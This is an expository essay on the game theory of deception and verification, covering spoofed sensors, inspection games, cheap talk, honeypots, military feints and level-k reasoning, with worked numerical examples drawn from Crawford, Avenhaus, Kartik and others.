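# When to Distrust a Trusted Signal: Levels of Reasoning about Deception

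## A trusted signal and an adversary who knows it is trusted

Many decisions rest on a signal that somebody else has reason to tamper with. A ship's crew reads its position off a satellite receiver, a customs officer clears a container because the scanner showed nothing, and an editor prints a tip because the source has been right before. People trust these signals because they have been right in the past. That record also makes them worth faking, since forging a signal that everyone ignores gains nothing. A would-be forger who expects distrust therefore leaves the signal alone, and it stays as reliable as before. Whoever distrusted it has then spent effort on checks when there was little to find.

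This is a practical problem at sea. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on Georgia Tech research into faked satellite positions. The same logic applies outside electronics. After someone poisoned the Ukrainian presidential candidate Viktor Yushchenko in 2004, one commentator said that a government wanting to kill an opponent would never try it at a meeting with government officials. Crawford (2005), in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, pointed out that if investigators believed this, such a meeting would be exactly the place to try it.

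Game theory deals with problems like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines it as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes with respect to the players' preferences, even if none of them intended those outcomes. An interaction is strategic when what each player should do depends on what the others will do.

### Verifier and adversary

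The verifier is the party that sees the signal and decides whether to accept it or pay for an inspection. The adversary is the party that gains when the verifier wrongly accepts. In the container example, customs is the verifier and the smuggler is the adversary. Spoofing means making a signal read "clear" when an untampered reading would raise an alarm. This includes feeding the scanner a stored image of last week's harmless cargo, but not merely hoping the scanner will miss the goods.

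The closest established models are inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes these as situations in which an inspectorate with limited resources checks whether another party is following agreed rules that it may have an interest in breaking. The inspectorate can raise a false alarm or miss a violation. A factory's quality control can make the same errors, but Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish it from inspection games because it involves no strategic adversary.

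A sensor's record is a weaker guide to its future performance when an adversary can adapt to it. A test that misses one cracked weld in ten will probably go on missing one in ten, because nobody is arranging for cracked welds to look sound. We can't assume the same of a scanner that has missed one smuggled load in ten. Its record covers only the methods smugglers have used so far, and they may change those methods once they learn how much customs relies on the scanner.

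In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) argues that assuming a party might cheat does not accuse it of anything. To show that honest behaviour is stable, analysts have to work out what a party would get by departing from it. The assumption can still look insulting or paranoid, and Avenhaus recalls that arms control officials often criticised analysts for assuming that a state might break a treaty it had ratified.

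### A worked example

A verifier faces an attack in 10% of cases. When there is no attack, its sensor reads "clear" 95% of the time and raises a false alarm the other 5%. When there is an attack and nobody has tampered with the sensor, it still reads "clear" 10% of the time. The verifier loses 1 point for each inspection and 20 points for each attack it accepts. Inspections are always right. The verifier inspects every alarm, so it only has to decide what to do when the sensor reads "clear".

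An accepted attack is worth 10 to the adversary. Spoofing reduces its payoff by 3 and always produces a "clear" signal. The number of attacks is fixed, and the adversary chooses only whether to spoof them.

Now count the verifier's costs over 1,000 cases, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless:

- If the verifier trusts "clear" and nobody spoofs, the sensor raises 45 false alarms and catches 90 attacks. That makes 135 inspections, costing 135. The 10 attacks it misses cost 20 each, or 200 together. The total is 335, which is 0.335 per case.
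- If the verifier trusts "clear" and the adversary spoofs every attack, the 45 false alarms still cost 45, and all 100 attacks get through at a cost of 2,000. That is 2.045 per case.
- If the verifier inspects everything, it pays for 1,000 inspections and accepts no attacks. That is 1.00 per case, whatever the adversary does.

Spoofing raises the verifier's loss from trusting the sensor about sixfold. The effective miss rate, which is the share of attacks that produce a "clear" reading through either sensor error or spoofing, has gone from 10% to 100% without any fault in the sensor. The sensor now produces 45 false alarms and catches no attackers, so the verifier would do slightly better to ignore it and accept every case, for a loss of 2.00. To the verifier, however, the change looks like an improvement, because alarms have dropped from 135 to 45.

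### Trust, spoof, inspect, trust again

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what one believes the other side will do. The payoffs below are the verifier's cost per case and the adversary's gain per attack.

| | Adversary does not spoof | Adversary spoofs every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier trusts "clear" | cost 0.335, gain 1 | cost 2.045, gain 7 |
| Verifier inspects everything | cost 1.00, gain 0 | cost 1.00, gain −3 |

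If a verifier trusts "clear", an adversary that knows this will spoof the signal. Attacking without spoofing gets through one time in ten, for an average payoff of 1, while spoofing gets through every time, for a payoff of 7 after subtracting 3 for the spoofing. A verifier that expects spoofing compares 2.045 with 1.00 and inspects everything.

An adversary that expects this stops spoofing, because it would lose 3 to produce a "clear" that changes nothing. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) makes the general point that nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores the message. The paper defines a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. But once the adversary stops spoofing, the verifier compares 1.00 with 0.335, and its best response is to trust "clear" again, as it did at the start of the chain.

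Every step in this chain is a correct reply to the step before it, and nothing in the numbers marks a place to stop. Two equally careful verifiers with the same data can end up with opposite policies because one of them went a couple of replies further than the other. (Level-k models, which count these replies, make the ladder precise enough to test.)

The puzzle is older than game theory. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated it with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Professor Moriarty pursues Holmes by train. Holmes can ride to Dover and escape to the Continent, or get off early at Canterbury. Moriarty, following behind, must choose between the same two stops. Holmes works out what Moriarty expects, Moriarty works out that Holmes has done so, and so on. *Wrestling with Complexity* (2013), a chapter in a history of game theory, quotes Morgenstern's conclusion that "from so much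 thinking, there would have come no action".

### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

The standard approach in game theory is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep left are in equilibrium, because neither gains by swerving right. None of the four boxes in the table is an equilibrium, because in each one, one side would do better by switching.

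The way out is to allow mixed strategies, in which a player chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the Holmes case this way in 1944, and Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* sets out the arithmetic. If both men get off at the same stop, Holmes dies and scores −100. If he reaches Dover while Moriarty waits in Canterbury, he scores 50. If he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on to Dover, he scores 0. If Holmes decides by tossing a fair coin and Moriarty guesses this, Moriarty can go to Dover and hold him to an average of −50. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 40% and to Canterbury with probability 60%, he averages −40 whichever stop Moriarty picks, so knowing these probabilities doesn't help Moriarty. Moriarty's best mix is 60% Dover and 40% Canterbury. When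 both men use their best mixes, Holmes is, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's phrase, "as good as 48% dead".

Ticket checks on public transport come closer to the verifier's problem. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, that is 5%, the rate at which paying and dodging cost a passenger the same on average. Passengers dodge with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's stakes. In this equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus reports that in Munich they covered only about half, although the actual figures roughly fitted his formula for how often to check. One reason he gives is that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking, so the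 checks were not purely random.

The running example also has a mixed equilibrium, but it is less clear how much this helps a verifier that meets a new adversary for the first time. Crawford notes that equilibrium often predicts behaviour well when players have had enough experience of similar games, and he cites a study of play at Wimbledon. In a novel situation, players have to reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone, so the predictions are less reliable. He also finds equilibrium unhelpful as advice in games like these, because if an opponent mixes in the equilibrium proportions, every action in a player's own mix does equally well and it hardly matters which the player picks.

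### Why not ignore the signal?

A verifier might decide to disregard the sensor altogether, and for some signals that is right. Cheap talk is a message that binds no one and doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, so its value depends on what the sender wants. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and is applying to a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding one. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

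The extreme case is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as with Holmes and Moriarty. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4* that cheap talk is uninformative in every equilibrium of such a game. Crawford explains that if the receiver gained by responding to the message, the sender would lose and would do better to make the message uninformative.

The sensor in the example is a different sort of signal because it responds to whether there is an attack unless the adversary spoofs it, at a cost of 3. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, distinguish free and undetectable deception, as in cheap talk, from costly deception, and add a model in which a detector sometimes exposes the deceiver. Spoofing the sensor is costly, and only an inspection can expose it. The verifier's position is harder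 here than in their model, because their detector has fixed error rates that the sender cannot alter, whereas here the adversary fakes the detector itself.

The example is also not zero-sum. If the adversary spoofs and the verifier inspects everything, the verifier's cost is 1.00 and the adversary's result is −3. If the adversary doesn't spoof and the verifier trusts "clear", the verifier's cost falls to 0.335 and the adversary's result rises to 1, so both are better off. Inspecting everything therefore wastes 0.665 per case when the adversary is not spoofing. When the adversary is spoofing every attack, trusting "clear" loses the verifier 1.045 per case compared with inspecting. Which mistake the verifier should worry about more depends on how likely spoofing is, which in turn depends on how much the adversary expects the verifier to trust the signal.

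## How likely spoofing must be before a good reading should be doubted

A verifier that sees a "clear" reading can inspect the case and lose 1, or accept it and risk losing 20. It should inspect if the chance of a hidden attack is above 1 in 20, because the expected loss from accepting is then greater than 1.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that a "clear" reading hides an attack. Here, that chance is the number of attacks that read "clear" divided by the number of all cases that do. If nobody spoofs, 1,000 cases produce 865 "clear" readings, 855 from harmless cases and 10 from attacks. The chance is 1.2%, and the verifier should trust the reading. If the adversary spoofs every attack, 100 of the 955 "clear" readings hide attacks. The chance is then 10.5%, and the verifier should inspect.

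### The threshold

Let π be the share of cases that are attacks, f the false-alarm rate, k the cost of an inspection, L the loss from an accepted attack and m the effective miss rate. Attacks that read "clear" make up πm of all cases, and harmless cases that read "clear" make up (1 − π)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule,

P(attack given "clear") = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Accepting costs L times this probability and inspecting costs k. Setting the first above the second and solving for m gives the condition for inspecting:

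m > k(1 − π)(1 − f) / [π(L − k)]

The numerator is what the verifier would lose by inspecting harmless cases. The denominator is the loss that inspections would prevent if every attack read "clear", minus the loss from doing those inspections. In the running example, the threshold is (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 19), or 0.45. An unspoofed attack reads "clear" 10% of the time and a spoofed one always does, so the effective miss rate reaches 0.45 when the adversary spoofs about 39% of its attacks.

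That is a large share of the attacks, but at the threshold only 39 of the 900 "clear" readings in 1,000 cases are fakes. A verifier can therefore have reason to start inspecting "clear" readings even when it correctly believes that about 96% of them are untampered.

The 39% need not be a frequency. A verifier that meets one unknown adversary can treat it as a degree of belief, and inspect if it thinks there is more than a 39% chance that this adversary would spoof an attack. The figure moves a good deal with the inputs:

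| Change to the example | Threshold for the effective miss rate | Share of attacks spoofed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 39% |
| Attacks are 5% of cases | 0.95 | 94% |
| Attacks are 20% of cases | 0.20 | 11% |
| An accepted attack costs 40 | 0.22 | 13% |
| The false-alarm rate is 20% | 0.38 | 31% |

The attack rate matters most here. If it is 5%, the verifier can keep trusting the sensor until nearly every attacker spoofs it. The extra false alarms explain the last row, which may look odd because more false alarms ought to make a sensor worse. They take harmless cases out of the "clear" pile, so attacks make up a larger share of what remains.

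The likelihood of spoofing affects the decision only when accepting an attack is between 9.55 and 86.5 times as bad as making one inspection. If the sensor is untampered, one "clear" reading in 86.5 hides an attack, so the verifier makes 86.5 inspections on average to find one. If accepting an attack is worse than making that many inspections, the verifier should inspect every "clear" reading, whether or not anyone spoofs. If the adversary spoofs every attack, the verifier makes 9.55 inspections on average to find one. If accepting an attack is less bad than making that many inspections, the verifier should accept every "clear" reading, even knowing that all attackers fake it.

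### What each side does in equilibrium

The verifier can use the threshold to decide whether to doubt a good reading at a given rate of spoofing, but the adversary chooses that rate with the verifier's policy in mind. As the first section showed, no pair of fixed policies is stable, so the equilibrium must be in mixed strategies. A player will mix between two actions only if both have the same expected utility, and this condition determines both the rate of spoofing and the rate at which the verifier doubts good readings.

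If the verifier accepts a share a of "clear" readings, the adversary earns 10 × 0.1 × a = a from an unspoofed attack and 10a − 3 from a spoofed one. These are equal when 9a = 3, so the verifier accepts one third of "clear" readings and inspects two thirds. The verifier is indifferent between accepting and inspecting when the effective miss rate is 0.45, so the adversary spoofs 39% of its attacks.

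As with the ticket checks, each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs rather than its own. Suppose the verifier loses 40 instead of 20 when it accepts an attack. In the new equilibrium it still inspects two thirds of "clear" readings, because the adversary's payoffs haven't changed. The adversary now spoofs only 13% of attacks, since less spoofing is enough to make the verifier indifferent between inspecting and accepting. If instead the adversary's gain doubles to 20, it still spoofs 39% of attacks, but the verifier inspects five sixths of "clear" readings.

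Over 1,000 cases in the original equilibrium, the sensor raises 100 alarms, 55 of them for real attacks. The verifier inspects all 100 alarms and 600 of the 900 "clear" readings, at a cost of 700. The 300 readings it accepts include 15 attacks, which cost another 300. The total is 1,000, or 1.00 per case, so the sensor saves the verifier nothing compared with inspecting every case. This is because the verifier is indifferent between inspecting and accepting "clear" readings, so inspecting them all would cost the same.

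A more accurate sensor doesn't help the verifier either. If the miss rate without tampering falls from 10% to 1%, the adversary spoofs 44% of attacks instead of 39%, and the verifier's cost stays at 1.00. The adversary's gain per attack does fall, from 0.33 to 0.03.

Installing a detector can leave a firm worse off even when nobody can tamper with the detector. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, modelled a firm that checks its computer logs by hand and may also install an intrusion detector. In the model, hackers choose whether to attack, and the detector's error rates are fixed. For some payoff values, installing the detector increases hacking and leaves the firm worse off.

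The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the adversary cannot spoof but can choose how often to attack. Without a sensor, the verifier is indifferent between inspecting and accepting when 5% of cases are attacks. With a sensor, if the threat of a check after an alarm is enough to deter attackers, the attack rate settles at about 0.3%, where an alarm is only just worth checking. If that threat is too weak, the verifier must also check some "clear" readings. It will do so only if attacks are common enough to make a "clear" reading suspicious, which takes an attack rate of 33%. In the model of Cavusoglu and colleagues, the firm recovers only part of the damage from a hack it catches, so the extra hacking costs it money even when the checks succeed.

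Which case applies depends on how the detection rate compares with the ratio of the hacker's gain to the penalty the hacker can expect if the firm checks. A later paper, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005), expresses this comparison as a critical detection rate, below which the detector has negative value. Above that rate the detector has positive value, which the paper attributes to the deterrence that better detection makes possible. It also finds that a firm never loses by using a detector configured optimally for the hackers it faces.

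### The price of a fake reading

Let c be the amount the adversary gives up to spoof a reading, which is 3 in the running example. If the verifier accepted every "clear" reading, spoofing would raise the adversary's gross gain from 1 to 10, a difference of 9. In equilibrium, the verifier inspects a fraction 1 − c/9 of "clear" readings. This is 94% when c is 0.5, a third when c is 6, and about 1% when c is 8.9.

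Over this whole range, the adversary spoofs 39% of attacks and the verifier's cost is 1.00 per case. Raising the cost of spoofing helps the adversary, whose gain per attack is one ninth of that cost, because the verifier trusts more readings and lets through unspoofed attacks as well as spoofed ones. Spoofing stops only when its cost passes 9, where it no longer benefits the adversary even if the verifier trusts every reading. The verifier's cost then drops from 1.00 to 0.335. Raising the cost of spoofing from 3 to 8 therefore doesn't reduce the verifier's cost in equilibrium, although this result does not bind a verifier that can commit to a checking rate in advance.

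When spoofing costs nothing, the verifier inspects every "clear" reading and so behaves as if it had no sensor. This matches a standard result, noted by Wolitzky, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, because the receiver can learn nothing from the messages and the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores them.

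Babbling is the only possible outcome in zero-sum games, and also when Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. Wolitzky points out that the zero-sum result does not cover every case in which the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite orders, because they may still differ in how much they care about each outcome. When interests are partly shared, a sender can credibly convey rough information, such as whether a quantity is high or low, and the closer the interests are, the more precise the message can be.

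### Lies that cost more the larger they are

In the sensor example, the adversary has only one possible lie, with a fixed penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models lies of every size. A sender knows its type t, a number between 0 and 1 such as the true quality of a product, and claims to be some type x. The receiver then takes an action a and wants it to equal t, while the sender wants it to be higher than t by a fixed bias b. In Kartik's main example, the sender loses (a − t − b)² + λ(x − t)², where λ sets how heavily lying is penalized. The second term may represent audits and fines, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

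When λ is zero, this is cheap talk, and the receiver learns nothing if the bias is 1/4 or more. When λ is above zero, some information gets through for any bias below λ + 1/4. In equilibrium nearly every sender exaggerates. Low types exaggerate by different amounts, so the receiver can work out the truth from each claim. Nobody can claim more than 1, so high types bunch together at or near the top, where the receiver cannot tell them apart.

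The dividing line in Kartik's formulas is about 0.63 when the bias is 0.5 and λ = 2. A sender of type 0.5 claims to be 0.74, and the receiver marks the claim down to 0.5. All types above 0.63 claim to be 1, and the receiver treats each of them as 0.82, their average.

The sender of type 0.5 lowers its own payoff by lying and fools nobody. Telling the truth wouldn't help, because the receiver expects exaggeration and would also mark down an honest report of 0.5. The running example is wasteful in the same way, because both sides would do better than in equilibrium if the adversary never spoofed and the verifier always trusted.

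Kartik also shows that gullible receivers have the same effect as a cost of lying. If the receiver may take claims at face value, a very large claim could lead them to take a more extreme action than even the sender wants. Claims approach the truth as λ grows very large, but as it shrinks towards zero, most types pool and exaggeration becomes extreme.

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, apply this structure to a drone that navigates by satellite. The spoofer's penalty rises with the square of the distance between the true and false coordinates. In the range of true positions they call undeceivable, the drone can correct the false report exactly. In the deceivable range, many positions lead to the same report, so the drone knows only that it is at one of them. It can then consult outside evidence, which they model as a noisy investigation into which part of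 the range it is in.

### Evidence that a message is false

Pawlick and colleagues build a game around evidence of this kind. The sender has one of two types and sends one of two messages, which may be true or false. A detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the message is false than when it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, then guesses the sender's type. Neither message carries a penalty, and the sender always wants the guess to be wrong.

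In the main application, the defender is the deceiver. A company's network contains real production machines and honeypots, which are decoys set up to trap intruders. Real machines are normally busy and honeypots idle, but the company can make either look like the other. The intruder, who is the verifier here, sees how busy a machine looks and may also notice signs of disguise. In the worked example, the intruder notices 90% of disguised machines and wrongly suspects 30% of undisguised ones.

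Game theorists sort the equilibria of such games by how much the messages give away:

- In a separating equilibrium each type sends its own message, so the receiver learns the truth. There is none in this game, because a sender whose messages revealed its type would do better to swap them.
- In a pooling equilibrium both types send the same message, which then tells the receiver nothing. This happens when one type is much more common than the other. If fewer than 19% of machines are honeypots, the intruder attacks everything, even a machine that shows signs of fakery. Above 67% it attacks nothing.
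- In a partially separating equilibrium the types send the two messages at different rates, so a message shifts the receiver's belief without settling the matter. This is the outcome between 19% and 67%. With 28% honeypots, the company leaves 47% of them looking idle and disguises the rest as busy, and it makes 9% of its real machines look idle. The intruder believes what it sees unless it notices signs of fakery, in which case it acts against appearances five times in six.

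As with the two limits on L in the running example, evidence of deception matters only if it could change the decision.

A detector's quality is the gap between its alarm rates for false and true messages, which for the intruder's detector is 90% minus 30%, or 60 percentage points. Detectors of the same quality can be tuned to flag too much or too little. For example, a detector that catches 70% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of truths has the same gap but raises fewer alarms. If both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad for the receiver, then in the partially separating range the sender tells the truth 75% of the time against the intruder's detector and only 25% against the other. A detector that flags too little misses lies more often than it wrongly flags truths, so lying is the better way to mislead the receiver. When a detector flags too much, the sender can often mislead the receiver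 by telling the truth, because a false alarm leads the receiver to disbelieve it.

More truthful messages do not make the receiver better off. In the numerical experiments of Pawlick and colleagues, the receiver does equally well with either of these detectors, because a sender known to lie three times in four is as informative as one known to tell the truth that often. The receiver does best when the detector's two error rates are equal, for instance when it misses 20% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of truths. A higher-quality detector never hurts the receiver in these experiments.

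Better detection by an intruder can also help the company deceiving it. When 10% of the company's machines are honeypots, an intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, which badly harms the real machines, while an intruder with a good detector sometimes holds back because of its readings. But when 40% are honeypots, the company prefers the intruder to have the poorest detector.

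The receiver's equilibrium strategy in this game also has the advantage that its expected payoff is the same however the sender behaves. In the running example, by contrast, the verifier's expected loss depends on how much spoofing there is. Spoofing subtracts from the adversary's payoff, so the adversary is indifferent between spoofing and not spoofing only if spoofed attacks succeed more often. In equilibrium, one in three spoofed attacks succeeds, compared with one in thirty unspoofed attacks.

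### When a clearer signal helps the attacker

In the models so far, what a deceiver gives up to fake a signal has been separate from the signal's accuracy. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) links the two. An attacker divides its forces between two places, one of which matters more to it. The defender sees a signal that points to one of the places, then divides its own forces. The more force the attacker sends to a place, the more likely the signal is to point there. A feint is force sent to the less important place to mislead the defender, which leaves less force for the real attack.

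The benchmark signal points to a place with a probability equal to the share of force sent there. If 70% of the force goes to Normandy, the signal points to Normandy 70% of the time. A noisy signal is less sensitive to the share of force than this benchmark, and a revealing signal is more so.

With a noisy signal, the attacker always sends most of its force to its real target and a small diversion to the other place. With a revealing signal, a small diversion would not fool the defender. A large diversion sent every time would also fail, because the defender would learn to defend the place the signal did not point to. The attacker therefore chooses at random between sending its whole force to the real target and attacking with less than half of it while the rest goes to the other place as a diversion.

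Less noise has opposite effects in the two cases. If an attacker cares about only one place, its score is its share of force there minus the defender's share. When the signal is almost uninformative, the attacker sends nearly everything there and the defender splits evenly, so the score is 0.5. The score falls to 0 at the benchmark, then rises to 0.25 when the signal is almost perfectly revealing. At that point the defender sends three quarters of its force where the signal points. An all-out attack therefore scores 1 − 0.75, and a sneak attack with almost half the force, which leaves the signal pointing elsewhere, scores 0.5 − 0.25.

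The attacker's prospects recover because a more sensitive signal takes less force to fake. When the signal reliably points to the larger force, the attacker can produce a false one with near certainty by diverting slightly more than half its force, which leaves almost half for the real attack. When the signal is noisy, making it clearer hurts the attacker because it mainly exposes the real attack. Hendricks and McAfee prove this last result only for a defender that is indifferent to risk.

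Unlike the receiver in a babbling equilibrium, the defender in this model never does best by ignoring the signal. If the defender ignored it, feints would waste force, so the attacker would stop making them. The signal would then be honest and worth following.

Hendricks and McAfee use the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944 to illustrate the noisy case. The Allies invented an army group under General Patton, with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover, to suggest that they would land at Calais. They also dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German command took the Normandy landing for the diversion and kept nineteen divisions at Calais after it began. In the model, the defender knows how often attackers feint but is sometimes unlucky. Crawford criticised this account and proposed an explanation based on limits to how far the two sides reason about each other.

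## Level-k reasoning: a ladder of replies that repeats

Two parties meeting for the first time may not reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone. Level-k models describe players who follow the chain of replies for a few steps and then stop. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that such models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

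### The definition

Level-k reasoning starts from the level-0 anchor, an assumption about how a player acts if they do not reason about the other side. A level-1 player best responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) traces this scheme to work by the economist Rosemarie Nagel in 1995.

Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, state the rule formally for two players. An anchor p assigns each player an action, or a random mix of actions. The levels then follow in order:

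- L¹ is the set of a player's best responses to the other player's part of p.
- Lᵏ⁺¹ is the set of a player's best responses to any belief that the other player will certainly choose from its own Lᵏ.

The definition uses sets because two actions may tie as best responses. The running example's ladder has no ties, so each level has a single action.

Players above level 0 are rational in the sense that they understand the game and choose the best action given their beliefs, although those beliefs may be wrong. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, treats level 0 as a player's naive model of other people, which need not describe any actual player.

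### The ladder for the sensor

Suppose a level-0 verifier trusts "clear" and a level-0 adversary does not spoof. A level-1 verifier expects no spoofing, so it also trusts "clear". A level-1 adversary expects the verifier to trust "clear", so it spoofs.

At level 2 the verifier expects spoofing and inspects everything. The level-2 adversary has a level-1 verifier in mind, which trusts, so it spoofs as well. Continuing in this way gives all the later levels:

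| Level | Verifier | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | trusts | does not spoof |
| 1 | trusts | spoofs |
| 2 | inspects | spoofs |
| 3 | inspects | does not spoof |
| 4 | trusts | does not spoof |
| 5 | trusts | spoofs |

At level 4, both sides behave as they did at level 0. Since each level depends only on the one before it, the pattern repeats every four levels.

A level-1 adversary spoofs every attack. A level-2 verifier correctly inspects and loses 1.00 per case. A level-4 verifier reasons further and expects an adversary that has foreseen inspections and given up spoofing, so it trusts the reading and loses 2.045 per case, the same as a level-0 verifier.

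A verifier one level above its adversary is always right, because it assumes exactly that opponent. A verifier three levels above is always wrong, and one five levels above is right again. If the verifier is two levels above, or on the same level, whether it is right depends on the level. For example, a level-2 verifier is right to inspect against a level-2 adversary but wrong to inspect against a level-0 one. The right level for a verifier to stop at therefore depends on where its adversary stops, and reasoning further does not by itself make the verifier safer.

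### Changing the anchor

The numbers on the ladder also depend on the anchor. The anchor could instead be a more suspicious level-0 verifier that inspects everything. Another common choice is to have both level-0 players act at random, so the verifier accepts half of "clear" readings and the adversary spoofs half of its attacks.

| Anchor | Verifier at levels 1 to 5 | Adversary at levels 1 to 5 |
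|---|---|---|
| Verifier trusts, adversary does not spoof | trust, inspect, inspect, trust, trust | spoof, spoof, don't, don't, spoof |
| Verifier inspects, adversary does not spoof | trust, trust, inspect, inspect, trust | don't, spoof, spoof, don't, don't |
| Both act at random | inspect, inspect, trust, trust, inspect | spoof, don't, don't, spoof, spoof |

With the random anchor, the effective miss rate at level 0 is 0.55, halfway between 0.1 and 1, which is above the threshold of 0.45, so a level-1 verifier already inspects. If attacks made up 5% of cases, the threshold would be 0.95 and the level-1 verifier would trust the signal. The rest of the ladder would then match the first row.

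All these ladders repeat the same cycle and differ only in where they start. We therefore cannot infer anything about a verifier's behaviour from the label "level 3" without knowing the anchor.

In games without communication, Crawford finds the evidence largely consistent with a random level 0. When there is a message, he starts instead from a truthful sender or a credulous receiver, because he thinks people first try to understand the message's literal meaning, even if it comes from an enemy, and only then consider why the sender might have sent it. He acknowledges that the evidence for this starting point is limited. A "clear" reading also has an obvious literal meaning, which is a reason to start the sensor ladder from trust.

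### Ladders that end or keep rising

The cycle comes from the game, since each side of the sensor game wants to do what the other does not expect. In some other games, further reasoning eventually leads to equilibrium. Crawford describes a betting game of this sort, which Isabelle Brocas and colleagues had used in an experiment. Three states, A, B and C, are equally likely. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Unless both of them bet, each gets 10. If both bet, they get the following amounts:

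| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Here the level-0 player bets at random, whatever it knows. A level-1 player 1 who learns that the state is A or B bets, because its payoffs of 25 and 5 average 15. At level 2, player 1 realises that player 2 would pass in state A, where player 2 gets 0 from betting. A bet could then go through only in state B, where player 1 gets 5, so player 1 passes. At level 3, player 2 realises that player 1 now bets only in state C, where player 2 gets 5, so player 2 passes too. No bet then goes through, which is also the equilibrium outcome.

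Exaggeration produces a third pattern. An analyst might rate a share on a scale and want investors to value it b points above its true quality. If the analyst expects investors to believe the rating, the analyst adds b. If the analyst expects them to subtract b, the analyst adds 2b, and if they are expected to subtract 2b, the analyst adds 3b, until the ratings reach the top of the scale. An investor who assumes one round of exaggeration too many estimates the quality b points too low. Assuming further rounds makes the error larger, whereas in the sensor game further rounds can bring it back to zero.

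### Three stories of successful deception

Crawford uses three stories to show what a theory of lying has to explain. In each, someone fools an opponent with a message that takes few or no resources to send, then wins in the less valuable of two possible ways.

The first is Operation Fortitude, the Allies' use of a fake army to suggest a landing at Calais instead of Normandy. Crawford simplifies the history and says the real events were much more complex. In his version, an undefended Calais would have been worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy. He notes that the Germans may have believed the message, or may have inverted it "one too many times". Inverting a message means acting as if it meant the opposite of what it says, so someone who inverts it twice acts the same way as someone who believed it.

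The second story comes from Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao is fleeing from another general, Kongming, and can take the easy Main Road or the awful Huarong Road. Both men would prefer the Main Road, other things being equal. Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao has read that "a show of force is best where you are weak", so he assumes the fires are a bluff, chooses the Huarong Road and is caught.

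The fires were an honest signal, and a traveller who believed them would have taken the Main Road and escaped. Kongming quotes a different maxim, about letting strong points look strong. Crawford places Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3, which fits a ladder that starts from a truthful sender and a credulous receiver. A level-1 sender lies, a level-2 receiver therefore believes the opposite of the message, and a level-3 sender defeats that receiver by telling the truth. In the sensor game, a level-2 verifier makes the corresponding mistake when it inspects everything even though its level-3 adversary has not touched the sensor.

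Crawford made up the third story, about two Oxford academics. Professor Gamma wants Alpha to review a thousand-page book that Alpha thinks is hopeless. Each will dine in college once that weekend, and everyone knows that Alpha can't refuse a favour at dinner. Alpha prefers to dine on Sunday and Gamma on Saturday. Alpha writes to tell Gamma that Alpha hopes to dine on Sunday, then books a place for Saturday. If Gamma believes the message and comes on Sunday, Alpha avoids the request but dines on the less convenient evening.

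Equilibrium analysis doesn't account for these stories, because in equilibrium the receiver would ignore a message that an enemy can send almost for free. It is also unclear why a sender whose lie might be believed doesn't use it to get the better prize. The Allies, for example, could have feinted at Normandy and attacked Calais.

Crawford raised the same question about Hendricks and McAfee's model of feints, in which the two places are interchangeable until the attacker picks its target. He also objected that fake tanks and false reports take far fewer resources than diverting a large part of an army.

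### Crawford's model of lying

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, answers these objections with a simpler game. It is a version of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. In Crawford's version the sender attacks one of two places and the receiver defends one of them. The sender gains, and the receiver loses, the following amounts:

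| | Receiver defends Normandy | Receiver defends Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais | a | 0 |
| Sender attacks Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The number a is greater than 1 because an undefended Calais is a better target than an undefended Normandy. Before the two sides choose, the sender announces "Calais" or "Normandy". The announcement does not affect the payoffs, and the sender does not have to follow it.

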